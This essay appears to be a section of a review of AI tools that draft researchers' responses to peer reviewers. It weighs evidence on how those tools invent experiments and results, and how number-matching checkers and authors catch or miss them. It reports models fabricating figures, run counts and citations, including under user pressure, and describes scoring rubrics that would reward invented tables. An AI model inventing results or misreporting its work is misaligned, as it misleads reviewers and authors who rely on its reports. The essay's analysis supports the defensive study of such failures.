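One of the examples printed in Paper2Rebuttal shows both the benefit and the risk. A reviewer thought that a proposition in a paper contradicted its main claim. An ordinary model, asked only for a reply, wrote that the authors had "clarified the text" around the proposition, as if the revision were finished. Paper2Rebuttal clearly improved on this by listing changes to make, a mathematical result to prove and plots to produce.

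But the plan's closing summary refers to plots "showing strong positive correlation (r > 0.9)," while its to-do list still includes generating the plots and calculating the correlations. That value could have come from the paper under review. If it did not, the system invented a result in a plan meant to prevent invented results, and an author who approved the plan without noticing would also have approved the result.

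### What nine authors thought of the drafts

The best evidence for Paper2Rebuttal comes from a study in which researchers rated draft replies to reviews of their own papers. Ma and colleagues recruited nine AI researchers who had submitted papers to CVPR 2026 and waited until the conference's response period was over. They took three or four reviewer comments from each submission, 33 in all, and generated four drafts for each comment. Two came from ordinary models given the paper and the review, and two came from Paper2Rebuttal running on the same models. The researchers rated each draft from 1 to 5 on three scales without knowing which system had written it.

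| System | Responsiveness and coverage | Faithfulness and argumentation | Communication and practical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 2.79 | 2.88 | 2.85 |
| Paper2Rebuttal with Gemini 3 Flash | 4.21 | 4.33 | 4.15 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 2.64 | 2.30 | 2.39 |
| Paper2Rebuttal with GPT-5-mini | 3.91 | 3.97 | 3.88 |

The choice of raters is a strength because these nine, unlike the people who rated RebuttalAgent's replies, knew which experiments had been run and so were well placed to recognize an invented ablation. The gains in faithfulness and argumentation are also large, at about a point and a half on the scale.

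However, that scale combines faithfulness with argumentation, so a draft can move from 3 to 4 because it contains fewer false statements or because it makes a better case with the same number of them. Ma and colleagues say the setup ensured that authors detected and penalized fabricated results, but they don't report how many anyone found. Scores on the other two scales rose by similar amounts, as they would if the authors simply liked these drafts better overall. With GPT-5-mini, faithfulness and argumentation did rise the most, by 1.67 points, compared with 1.27 and 1.49 for the others.

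A model judge also scored the same 33 sets of drafts, but its scores improved much less. On its 0-to-5 scale for argumentation, the gains were 0.21 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.42 with GPT-5-mini. Perhaps the authors recognized inventions in the ordinary drafts that the judge had counted as evidence. But the judge's gains were smaller on the other scales too, so it may just have tended not to give low scores. The researchers could have settled this with the same 33 comments by asking each author to mark every result that did not exist.

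### Scores that favor a reported result

In their main tests, Ma and colleagues used 106 review discussions about 20 ICLR papers, and Gemini 3 Flash scored each response on nine components. Paper2Rebuttal raised the average score with all four models they tried, for example from 3.85 to 4.23 when Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the responses. The largest gains were in how specifically the responses addressed the paper.

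"Evidence support" improved much less, from 3.30 to 3.39 with Gemini 3 Flash, and was the system's lowest component with every model. The scoring guide helps explain this:

| Score for evidence support | What the response offers |
|---|---|
| 5 | New quantitative results, specific comparisons or rigorous derivations |
| 4 | Existing data from the paper, or detailed logical deduction |
| 3 | Qualitative reasoning or citations |
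| 2 | Promises to fix the problem, or assertions without proof |

A placeholder contains no result, so it can't score 5 for new data, and the judge might reasonably score it 2, as a promise. An invented table would look like a 5. Each component is one ninth of the final score, so moving from 2 to 5 adds 0.33 points, nearly as much as the 0.38 that Gemini 3 Flash gained from the whole system. A developer who tuned a drafting tool to this score would have a reason to remove the placeholders.

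A drafting tool that has no access to new experiments and doesn't invent results should score below 5 on many of these comments, so the low score for evidence doesn't mean the system failed. The gains elsewhere also don't show that it stopped inventing results.

Ma and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. The checkers are extra steps that look for missed concerns, weak links to evidence and inconsistent promises. Removing them changed the nine scores only slightly, by between −0.06 and +0.03, or about −0.01 on average. The score for evidence support stayed at 3.39 in the results table, although the text gives a drop to 3.33. Removing the search for outside literature had a larger effect, lowering the specificity score by 0.30.

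The scores don't measure fabricated evidence, so the checkers' small effect on them doesn't show that the checkers fail to catch it. In one printed example, the version without checkers answered a question about two terms with a glossary that included loosely related concepts. The version with checkers gave a more useful reply, promising two specific edits, but neither reply reports an experiment. The only checker prompt in the appendix is designed to find overlooked reviewer comments, not unsupported results.

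They did not test the system without its action items or without the instruction to use "[TBD]," the two parts aimed most directly at preventing fabrication. It would be easy to run the system with and without each part and count the drafts with unsupported results.

The main tests also ran without anyone approving the plans. Ma and colleagues consider the scores a conservative lower bound because authors could only improve the drafts, which may well be true of quality. But the tests skipped the step at which an author is supposed to stop an invented result, so they don't measure how reliably authors do this. The nine researchers rated finished drafts, and Ma and colleagues don't mention them editing the plans first.

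### Defending only what the paper contains

Another option is to use the existing paper to answer every comment, without mentioning new experiments. Han, Yu and colleagues at the University of Illinois built a system that does this, described in *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)* (2026). The system splits a review into separate points, retrieves the 15 most relevant paragraphs for each, chooses a line of argument and writes a reply.

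Han and colleagues consider two kinds of argument, clarification and justification. Clarifying means telling the reviewer that they have missed or misunderstood something. Justifying means accepting the reviewer's observation but arguing that it doesn't undermine the paper. Han and colleagues acknowledge that authors also commonly admit a weakness or run an experiment, but they leave out both options. They say that language models already admit weaknesses too readily and that a system that handles only text can't run experiments. They also worried that the model would promise new experiments as a way to avoid the reviewer's point, so their prompts forbid promises of future work.

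If a reviewer asks for a comparison with baseline X, the system can reply that the comparison is already in the paper or that the paper's claim does not depend on it. The second reply suits conferences such as CVPR, which discourages new experiments in responses, but it is a poor answer when the reviewer is right that the claim needs the comparison. The system cannot give the honest reply in that case, which is that the authors should have run the comparison but did not.

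The prompts rule out promises and require factual replies with evidence from the paper, but they do not explicitly ban made-up results. In the prompt that proposes arguments, the sample comment is about a missing ablation, and the first sample answer is "we have actually included such experiment in the paper." If the paper contains no such experiment, that answer is fabricated evidence.

Han and colleagues deliberately hide the paper from the model at this stage so that it will suggest more varied arguments. They rely on a second component, the planner, to discard the ones that the paper does not support. The planner gives each suggestion i a score sᵢ for how well the retrieved paragraphs support it, then calculates its confidence in the best one:

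confidence = exp(s_best) / Σ exp(sᵢ)

The system uses the best suggestion only if this confidence is at least 0.8. But the formula compares the suggestions with one another, so a false claim can pass the threshold if the other suggestions score even lower. For example, the confidence is 0.93 both when one suggestion scores 6 and four others score 2, and when one scores −2 and the four others score −6.

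The planner's reported accuracy of 98.64% measures how closely its choices resemble human ones, not whether the arguments it chooses are true. In the test, it had to pick the one argument taken from a successful human response out of six, the other five written by a model. A version that never saw the paper still chose correctly 61.55% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing, so much of the difference between the human and model arguments must lie in the arguments themselves. Access to the relevant paragraphs did raise accuracy a great deal, which shows that the planner also uses the paper.

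The planner supplies an argument for about 62% of reviewer points. For the rest, the model writes a reply from the retrieved paragraphs without a supplied argument. Han and colleagues say many of these remaining points depend heavily on details of the paper under review. Such points would include some requests for specific experiments.

The DRPG evaluation used GPT-4o to judge which of two responses was better. With Qwen3-8B as the writer, DRPG beat the authors' real responses in 60.65% of comparisons. GPT-4o's instructions list consistency with the paper as a criterion, but describe its input as only a review and two responses. If that description is complete, GPT-4o had no paper to check the responses against. It was also instructed to disregard promises of future work, which would disadvantage an author who honestly offered to run an experiment.

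Han and colleagues suggest connecting DRPG to an automated research system that could run the missing experiments. This would give DRPG real results to report, but the agent in Tokyo also had real results and still claimed three runs when there had been one.

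## Automatic checks of a draft against the study's own results

Developers can also check a draft after the model writes it. If the author supplies a file of real results, a short program can compare every number in the draft with that file. The program doesn't require a language model and gives the same answer every time.

### Matching numbers to a results table

The program extracts each number from the draft and looks for it among the supplied values. It also tries permitted calculations, such as rounding a value or subtracting one from another. If nothing matches, it blocks the draft or flags the number for the author.

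Suppose that an author supplies these invented results:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline A | 81.2% |
| Baseline B | 82.7% |
| The authors' method | 84.3% |

The model drafts this reply: "Our method reaches 84.3% accuracy, 1.6 points more than baseline B. Without the memory module, it still reaches 82.1%."

| Number in the draft | Support in the table | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 84.3 | The third row | Pass |
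| 1.6 | 84.3 − 82.7 | Pass |
| 82.1 | None | Flag |

The author can then delete the last sentence or, if someone did run that ablation, add its result to the file. A flagged number is missing from the file but may still be correct.

Permitting calculations also makes invented numbers more likely to pass. If the draft claimed that removing the memory module lowers the score by 1.5 points, the program would accept it, because the two baselines happen to differ by 1.5. The risk grows quickly with the number of results, since three values have three pairwise differences and 100 values have 4,950. If those 100 values are accuracies between 70% and 90%, almost any made-up gain of a few points will match one of the differences.

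### Matching the right result

For papers by the research agents described earlier, checking a result by searching for the same value anywhere in the agents' files is nearly useless. This check accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported results that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had identified by hand.

They built a stricter checker that also compares words. It collects the words around a number in the paper (C) and the words that label a matching entry in the files (E), then calculates

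score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where |C ∩ E| is the number of words the two sets share and |C ∪ E| is the number of different words in both together. One paper gave a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the files contained an entry called "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. This match scored 0.38, well above the threshold of 0.12. Another paper gave an encoder's result as 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting and scored only 0.11.

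The checker then repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered values and certifies the original number only if that number scores higher than all of them. This second test reduced the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3% in the evaluation by Alfaqeeh and colleagues.

| Method | Supported numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
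|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 100% | 94% |
| Stricter checker | 49% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the best matches | 95% | 36% |

The stricter checker left 126 numbers uncertified, but 80 of those had support, so blocking every uncertified number would have stopped more supported numbers than unsupported ones. Among the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for tuning, the checker and Claude both accepted 52, and 51 of these had support.

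A tool that drafts author responses can check their numbers more easily if the author gives it one clearly labeled table instead of a folder of logs, because a wrong number is less likely to match an entry in a small table by chance. A response usually contains few enough numbers for the author to look at every one the tool flags.

### Paper Pilot's test of a rule against invention

In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) used number matching to measure how often models invent results with and without rules against doing so. Their system, from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, guides authors through writing a paper with a language model and requires their approval at each stage.

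The researchers made up three small sets of results, on mapping floods, classifying land cover and estimating air pollution. For each set, they asked a model to write a results section reporting five findings, two of which required a quantity missing from the data, such as a p-value, a confidence interval or the computing time. They ran each task with and without the rules, 10 times each way with gpt-4o-mini and five times each way with gpt-5.2, for 90 drafts in total.

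The main measure is how often a draft contained an invented number for a missing quantity. A secondary measure counts every number in the draft that matches neither a supplied value nor a simple calculation from the data.

| Model and measure | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, missing quantities given an invented number | 60 of 60 (100%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| gpt-4o-mini, unsupported numbers among all numbers | 68 of 329 (21%) | 9 of 182 (5%) |
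| gpt-5.2, missing quantities given an invented number | 22 of 30 (73%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |
| gpt-5.2, unsupported numbers among all numbers | 49 of 387 (13%) | 8 of 211 (4%) |

With the rules, gpt-4o-mini left a placeholder for 44 of the 60 missing quantities, and gpt-5.2 left one for all 30. Neither model left any placeholders without the rules. Drafts written under the rules also contained far fewer numbers, so the percentages understate the improvement. Unsupported numbers per draft fell from 2.3 to 0.3 with gpt-4o-mini, and from 3.3 to 0.5 with gpt-5.2.

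The prompt instructs the model never to invent a finding and to write "[TBD: ...]" with a description of the evidence it needs. It also states that a draft citing anything outside the supplied papers will fail its approval gate, the point at which a person accepts or rejects it. The test did not enforce this gate. Number matching was used to score finished drafts and blocked none of them, so the results show the effect of the instructions rather than of an automatic check. The results include the kind of count that Miyai and colleagues did not report for their own ban on invented results.

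Under the rules, gpt-4o-mini gave invented numbers for 16 missing quantities, but the overall count included only nine unsupported numbers. Jha and colleagues do not explain the difference. The overall count may have missed some invented numbers because they happened to match the data, like the 1.5 points in the example above. It can also wrongly include real results, because a results section may round or restate data in ways the program doesn't recognize.

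This is a small test, and Jha and colleagues call it preliminary. The 90 drafts repeat only three tasks, both models come from OpenAI, and gpt-4o-mini dates from 2024. The prompt they print is a shortened version of Paper Pilot's rules and mostly concerns citations. Writing a results section also differs from responding to a reviewer who is pressing for the missing number.

Jha and colleagues tested how models respond to pressure from a user, but only for citations. After a model left placeholders for references it lacked, the user insisted that the editor would not accept the placeholders. gpt-4o-mini then supplied forbidden citations for 26 of 36 gaps, and gpt-5.2 did so for two of 24. If models treat results the same way, an author could undo much of the protection by telling a weaker model to fill in the blanks.

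### Blocking a draft automatically

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent with an enforced check on the numbers in its drafts. As experiments run, software records every result under the experimental condition that produced it. The writing model can read this record but can't change it. After the model has written a draft, the software compares each number with the recorded results for the same condition. The software rejects the draft if a number in the abstract, results or experiments section has no match. In other sections, it replaces unmatched numbers with a placeholder. Matching by condition should stop errors like the 1.5 points above, since the record would contain no results for a version without the memory module.

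*VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such checks work on 16 folders of code, logs and reports produced by AI agents. Seven of the folders had defects. The program traces numbers to the logs and scans the code for suspicious patterns. One rule requires both ends of a confidence interval to appear on the same line of a log, which is a sensible precaution given that Jr. AI Scientist fabricated confidence intervals.

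The program blocked five of the seven defective folders, one of them for a reason unrelated to its actual error. It also blocked two of the nine sound folders. The report in one of these gave a confidence interval that its writer had correctly calculated from the logged results and explained in the text. The report in the other described a result as 1.4598 points "below" another, while the log had −1.4598.

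Yang and colleagues had already seen these folders when they finalized the program, so it may do worse on new ones. They then ran it on 18 new reports without defects, where it wrongly flagged 0.69% of the numbers. This false alarm rate is low, but a test on reports without defects cannot measure how many defects the program would miss.

OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, read the original 16 folders and identified all seven defective ones with no false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest passing unmatched numbers to a model like this for a second look instead of blocking the draft immediately. That seems reasonable for author responses too, as long as the author also sees the flags.

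### Linking each number to its source

Some systems have the model record where each number comes from as it writes, so software doesn't have to work out the source afterward.

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, had models write the name of a data field wherever a value belonged. With the table above, a model might write "Our method reaches {{ours.accuracy}}," and software would insert 84.3%. The model can't miscopy the value because the software fills it in. If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the software can print "undefined," which works much like a placeholder. But the model can still type an invented number as ordinary text unless the developer forbids it.

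Researchers tested the method on summaries of basketball games. Three of them checked the references in 20 examples and found 99.8% correct with GPT-3.5 and 99.5% with GPT-4. When a simple program instead searched the finished text for matching values, only 35% and 46% of its links were correct. A basketball table contains many repeated small numbers, so the gap would probably be narrower for a short results table.

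In a study with 60 people, readers took 20% less time to decide whether a summary contained an error when they could see the source of each number. They were no better at finding errors, but they felt 5% more confident. Faster checking is useful to an author with five days to respond, but the added confidence is a drawback because accuracy did not improve.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a similar system for statistics from organizations such as the World Bank. The model attaches an identifier to each number, and the display software compares the number with the stored value. Any number without an identifier remains unverified, and the model can't change that by writing "verified" beside it. The developer chooses whether to require an exact match or allow rounding. In Solatorio's example, the stored growth rate is 5.69201612823412%, so "5.69%" fails an exact match.

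A loose rounding rule can let errors through. Solatorio's formula rounds both numbers before comparing them, so when rounding to whole numbers, a draft could report 6.4 for a stored value of 5.7 and still pass. Rounding only the stored value, to the precision used in the draft, is safer. Solatorio proves how the system behaves but does not report measured accuracy, and leaves calculated values such as ratios to future work.

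*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) does cover calculated values. It describes data-to-paper, a system that analyzes a dataset and writes a paper in which a reader can click on a number and follow it to a table, the output file, and then the lines of code that produced it. For a calculated value, the model writes the formula and an explanation, and software does the arithmetic. The 1.6 points in the example would appear with the formula 84.3 − 82.7, and both numbers in the formula would have links. If a value is missing, the model must write "[unknown]," and the system then abandons the run. A drafting tool could instead stop and ask the author for the result.

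### False claims that pass a number check

None of these number checks would flag the sentence "Additional experiments confirmed robustness", because it contains no number. RebuttalAgent's canonical-space reply would also have passed, because it reported its supposed experiments without numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker skips whole numbers because most are counts, labels or years, so it would miss a false claim that results are averages over three runs.

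Claims that a revision has already been made need a different check. Kong and colleagues recommend tracking changes between versions of the manuscript, much as ICLR already does with revised papers.

A false claim can also contain a correct number. "Our method reaches 84.3%, so it works on any dataset" would pass an automatic check because the table contains 84.3. When Ifargan and colleagues had data-to-paper repeat a published medical study 10 times, it analyzed the data correctly every time but misinterpreted the results in two papers, and links to the code would not have revealed those mistakes.

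Editing can also introduce overstatement. Jha and colleagues asked models to make cautious paragraphs more compelling. Without Paper Pilot's rules, all 45 revisions added an unsupported number or promotional language, or removed a hedge. With the rules, 28 of 45 still did, mostly by removing hedges.

The results file may also be wrong. In one of the folders that VeriLoop's number check passed, a script had divided by the wrong sample size, so the report matched the log but the error rates in both were wrong. An agent can also produce a log by running an experiment on made-up data. *Beyond the Text* (2026) checks papers written by agents for several problems, including code that generates synthetic data when the paper names a dataset. In *YouRA* (2026), two automated analyzers agreed that 27 of 30 papers from its own system used real data, compared with 17 of 30 from AI Scientist v2 and 11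 of 30 from MLR-Agent.

Scanning the code helps with some of these cases. VeriLoop's program looks for results typed directly into a script and for random data that the script substitutes when the real data fail to load. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that runs a paper's code to test its claims, which could expose results the code can't produce. But if the code simulates its data, rerunning it may produce the same false result. Automated warnings also need checking. *YouRA* reports that people reviewed 85 warnings of faked experimental results and agreed with 64.

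Number matching is still worth doing. Yang and colleagues cite FabScore, an audit of AI-generated papers in which 85.9% of fabricated results contradicted the logs. For author responses, though, the authors usually supply the results file, and matching can't catch an invented result that an author has typed into it.

### Finding unsupported claims in prose

Software has to compare a sentence's meaning with a source to catch a false claim that contains no number. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current detectors do this, using peer reviews instead of author responses. The researchers had a language model insert errors, such as wrong numbers, false attributions and exaggerations, into human-written reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. The detectors then had to find claims that the reviewed paper contradicted or did not support.

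The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Detector | Whole reviews | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, a ready-made hallucination detector | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2, with instructions only | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned for this task | 0.90 | 0.91 |

GPT-5.2's score on whole reviews is worse than it looks, because a program that flagged every review would score about 0.67. This baseline assumes that about half of the reviews contained an inserted error, as the reported figures imply. GPT-5.2 did much better when it judged one sentence at a time, which suggests that a drafting tool should check sentences separately.

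Fine-tuning helped a great deal, and the improvement remained when Lin and colleagues used other models to insert the errors. But errors are much rarer in real reviews than in the benchmark. Human annotators found 20 in 1,161 real reviews. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B detected all 20, with a false alarm rate of 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, there were about 250 false alarms, or more than 12 for every real error. False claims may be more common in AI-drafted responses than in human reviews, in which case a larger share of the warnings would be correct.

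Without fine-tuning, models were also better at identifying the type of error when it involved a number or a name than when it was an exaggeration. A simple program can already check numbers, so a general-purpose model may be least helpful with the exaggerations that the program misses.

To check an author response, a detector would also need any new results the author has supplied. Otherwise it would probably flag a real ablation run last week as well as an invented one. Lin and colleagues did not test detectors on author responses, so how well the detectors would identify an invented experiment there is unknown.

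## Checking by the authors: what is required and how well it works

A program can compare a draft with a results file, but it can't determine whether the authors ran an experiment that is missing from the file. The authors can, and the developers of drafting tools leave the final check to them.

RebuttalAgent's developers write that authors "must view the generated output critically" to make sure it is accurate, fair and reasonable. Han and colleagues acknowledge that DRPG and other drafting tools can hallucinate, and ask authors to verify every draft before submitting it.

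Neither team describes a feature that makes authors do this. An author can copy a draft into the conference's web form without confirming any of its claims. Both teams have published their code, so users could remove a confirmation step even if there were one.

RebuttalAgent's developers say they want it to guide "fresh scholars," or people new to research. A doctoral student often knows better than anyone which experiments the team has run. But someone who has never answered a reviewer may not realize that "we have not run this experiment" is an acceptable reply, and may trust a confidently worded draft that avoids saying so.

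### Correcting the tool before it writes

An author can also step in before there is a finished draft to check. Ma and colleagues have the author approve a plan first. Khatri and Patwardhan (2026), in *Defend*, describe a tool that breaks the plan into smaller decisions and lets the author correct each one. It handles a review as follows:

1. It splits the review into segments and drafts a reply to each. If the author accepts a reply, the tool moves on.
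2. If the author rejects a reply, the tool judges whether the reviewer's comment is valid and shows its judgment as a sentence the author can correct.
3. If the comment is not valid, the tool proposes a reason, such as that the reviewer misread the paper. The author can correct this too.
4. It proposes an action, such as answering the question, conceding the criticism or promising the work for the final version. Again, the author can change it.
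5. It writes a new reply based on these decisions, and the author can edit the text.

An author who has not run a comparison can therefore have the tool promise it or concede the point. DRPG allows neither.

The order of the steps is a weakness, though, because the tool shows its questions only after the author has rejected the first draft of a reply. An author who doesn't notice an invented ablation in that draft will accept the reply and never see the questions.

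One of the available actions can also lead to an invented result. If the author tells the tool that the requested work is finished, its instruction for the reply is to "specify the task has already been done and pinpoint where." Suppose a reviewer asks for a comparison with baseline X, and the author finished it yesterday. The tool receives the paper, the comment and the chosen action, but Khatri and Patwardhan do not list new results among its inputs. These inputs indicate that the comparison exists, but not its result or where it will appear in the paper. Unless the author adds those facts, the model has to be vague or make them up.

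### What the Defend tests measured

Khatri and Patwardhan tested four ways of drafting replies with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on 185 segments from 13 reviews of four papers. A model judge assessed whether each reply was factually correct and whether it pushed back on the reviewer when the authors had done so. The judge had access to the authors' real reply to the same segment, and therefore to at least some results that were missing from the paper. Most of the judges described earlier had no such access.

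| How the model drafted the reply | Factually correct | Pushed back when the authors did |
|---|---|---|
| From the whole review at once | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| One segment at a time | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| One segment at a time, using its own decisions | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| One segment at a time, using correct decisions | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The last row represents the author's help, but no authors took part in this test. The correct decisions came from two researchers who labeled the segments, basing the action labels on the authors' real replies. The row therefore shows what might happen if an author corrected every wrong decision. Even then, the judge found about one reply in four factually incorrect. Some segments were summaries or praise, which are easy to answer truthfully, so accuracy on criticisms may be lower.

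The gain in factual correctness, from 0.62 to 0.74, is better evidence that steering helps than the big gain in the last column. For that column, the judge scored whether the model did what the authors had done, and the labels had already given the model that information. Four papers are too few to show how much steering would help on other papers.

On its own, the model made poor decisions. Its F1 score was 0.53 for judging whether a comment was valid, a yes-or-no question, and only 0.16 for choosing an action. An author would have a lot to correct, and each proposal is more model output that a busy author might approve without checking. The first researcher could have done the same when labeling, because they started from actions that a model had suggested. The second researcher initially agreed with 80% of the resulting labels.

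Khatri and Patwardhan also asked six researchers in machine learning and language processing to try the tool and rate it from 1 to 5. All six had written at least one author response.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The reply is factually accurate and grounded in the paper | 3.92 |
| I felt in control of the final content | 4.08 |
| The tool reduced the effort and time required | 4.25 |
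| I would use it for real responses | 3.80 |

These ratings suggest that people find this way of working comfortable. They provide little evidence of whether it stops fabrication, because the study had no comparison group and no count of the errors that participants caught or missed. It is also unclear whether participants were answering reviews of their own papers. If they weren't, they could check a reply against the paper but could not know which other experiments the authors had run.

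### Why authors should be good checkers, and why they may not be

An author who ran the experiments can often recognize an invented one immediately. For example, "We repeated the study with three random seeds" sounds routine to a reviewer, but an author who ran it only once knows the claim is false. Claims about revisions are even easier to check, because any author can open the manuscript and see whether the text has changed.

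The schedule leaves authors little time for careful checking. At NeurIPS, they have five days to write their responses and may be running new experiments at the same time. Four responses of the maximum length total more than 6,000 words.

Those experiments also make checking harder in another way. An unfamiliar number in a draft would normally look suspicious, but during the response period everyone expects new numbers. A senior author who sees an ablation that wasn't in the paper may assume that a student ran it overnight, while the student may assume that someone else on the team supplied it. Machine learning papers often have many authors, and the one editing the response may have run none of the experiments.

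An invented result can also closely match the paper's real findings, as the made-up confidence intervals from Jr. AI Scientist did. An author who checks only whether such a result is plausible will find nothing wrong.

Finally, the mistake usually benefits the author checking for it, because a model that has learned from successful responses will tend to invent results that favor the paper. Authors have less reason to question a number that answers the reviewer's main objection than one that makes their method look worse than expected. This need not be dishonest, since people generally examine unwelcome information more closely than welcome information. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects authors who check AI drafts.

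### Doctors who sent the errors on

The most direct evidence on experts checking AI drafts comes from medicine. Some health systems have a language model draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through online portals. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained false statements or omissions that could harm the patient.

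According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unchanged. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with a given error, but only seven to nine sent the draft unchanged, so several must have edited the text and still left the error in. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error, yet 75% considered the drafts safe.

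An author's miss rate could be lower, because authors already know what they did, whereas a doctor may have to search a patient's record or recall a guideline to find an error. The doctors also knew that no real patient would receive their replies, which may have made them less careful. But an author may have a reason to let an invented result through, since it could help get the paper accepted, whereas a doctor gains nothing from a wrong answer about a medication. The study had only 20 doctors and four errors, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for authors. It is still good evidence against assuming that an expert who reads a draft before sending it will catch most of the mistakes.

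Thorough checking also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The researchers compared real replies with ones generated by several models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. According to a summary by C4TBH, a Dartmouth research center, the AI drafts often contained errors and irrelevant details, and correcting them could take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

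The same may be true of a response full of technical claims. The six people who tried Defend felt it saved them time, but an author who traces every claim to a log file uses up some of that time. Authors who use a drafting tool because they are short of time are the least likely to check this way.

Showing the source of each number can make checking faster without making it more accurate. In the study of basketball summaries described earlier, readers who could see the sources worked faster and felt more confident, but found no more errors. An experiment that was never run is even harder to spot this way because it has no source to display, so an author would have to notice that a sentence lacks a link and ask why.

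A team can make checking easier by working through a list of claims instead of reading the draft from start to finish. One author copies out every sentence that reports a result, an experiment or a completed revision, and writes beside it the name of the person who did the work. That person then opens the log or the manuscript and confirms the claim. This is easier than judging whether the draft reads well, because whether someone did the work has a definite answer. If nobody did it, the team deletes the claim.

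It would be fairly simple to test whether these checks work. Researchers could recruit authors after a conference's response period, generate draft responses to the reviews of their papers, and insert a few invented ablations and revisions. They could then count how many each author removed, with and without the list. The deadline would need to be realistic, since authors might check much more carefully with plenty of time than they would during a real response period.

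### Invented references that authors missed

Far more data exist on invented references than on invented results, because outsiders can check the references. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) note in *Phantom References* that, in scientific papers generally, hallucinations in technical statements are difficult to assess. Their study instead examines invented citations that got past reviewers at leading conferences.

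Even careful authors can miss a fabricated reference. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that these tools hallucinate, so he checked all the references. The chatbot still added a false one, which went unnoticed through several rounds of revision until the journal's editor questioned it.

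Other researchers don't check at all. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% copied and pasted entries into their reference lists without checking them. He also cites a study that found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, almost all from 2025. According to The Decoder, the AI-detection company GPTZero found more than 50 invented references in submissions to ICLR 2026.

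After his own mistake, Topaz led an audit of nearly 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers. The Lancet published it as a letter in May 2026. The team used software to find references whose titles matched no existing publication, and a language model to help separate invented references from real ones with harmless problems such as shortened titles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the team could verify 97.1 million references, and that 4,046 of these, in 2,810 papers, were invented.

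The table takes the share of affected papers from Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) and the number of invented references from The Decoder.

| Period | Papers with an invented reference | Invented references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 by the end of the year |
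| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The last column counts references, so one paper can contribute many. In the worst example Topaz gave, 18 of 30 references were invented. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, so a few papers with many do not explain the increase.

The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have been published. That timing fits AI as the cause, but Practical Neurology notes that the audit could not rule out other causes, such as paper mills, which sell fake papers to researchers.

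The audit probably missed many invented references because it excluded any without a PubMed identifier, the number that a US database assigns to a biomedical paper. An invented paper has no genuine identifier. The team estimated that about 91% of its warnings were correct, but it did not estimate how many invented references it missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter also left out considerable detail about its methods.

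Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when the team checked in February 2026. Many of the papers were recent, some published only weeks earlier, and publishers may not have known about most of the problems before the audit found them. The figure is therefore better evidence that nobody was checking than that publishers refuse to correct errors they know about.

### What references can show about invented results

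In each of those 2,810 papers, the authors, reviewers and editors all missed an error that a quick search could have exposed. Telling authors they are responsible for checking therefore does not ensure that they check.

It doesn't show how often their checks fail, because the audit counted only the invented references that survived to publication. Here are two sets of invented assumptions that would both produce the early 2026 rate of 1 in 277, or 0.36%:

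| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who use AI for their references | 30% | 60% |
| Share of those drafts with an invented reference | 5% | 20% |
| Papers affected if nobody checked | 1.5% | 12% |
| Papers affected at publication | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Share of affected drafts that get past every check | 24% | 3% |

Checking misses about a quarter of the bad drafts in the first case and very few in the second. The published rate is the same in both, so it can't show how well authors check unless we also know how many drafts were bad before checking.

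An invented experiment ought to be easier for an author to catch than an invented reference, because the author should know which experiments the team ran but may not have read every paper in a long reference list. Anyone else would probably find the invented experiment much harder to catch.

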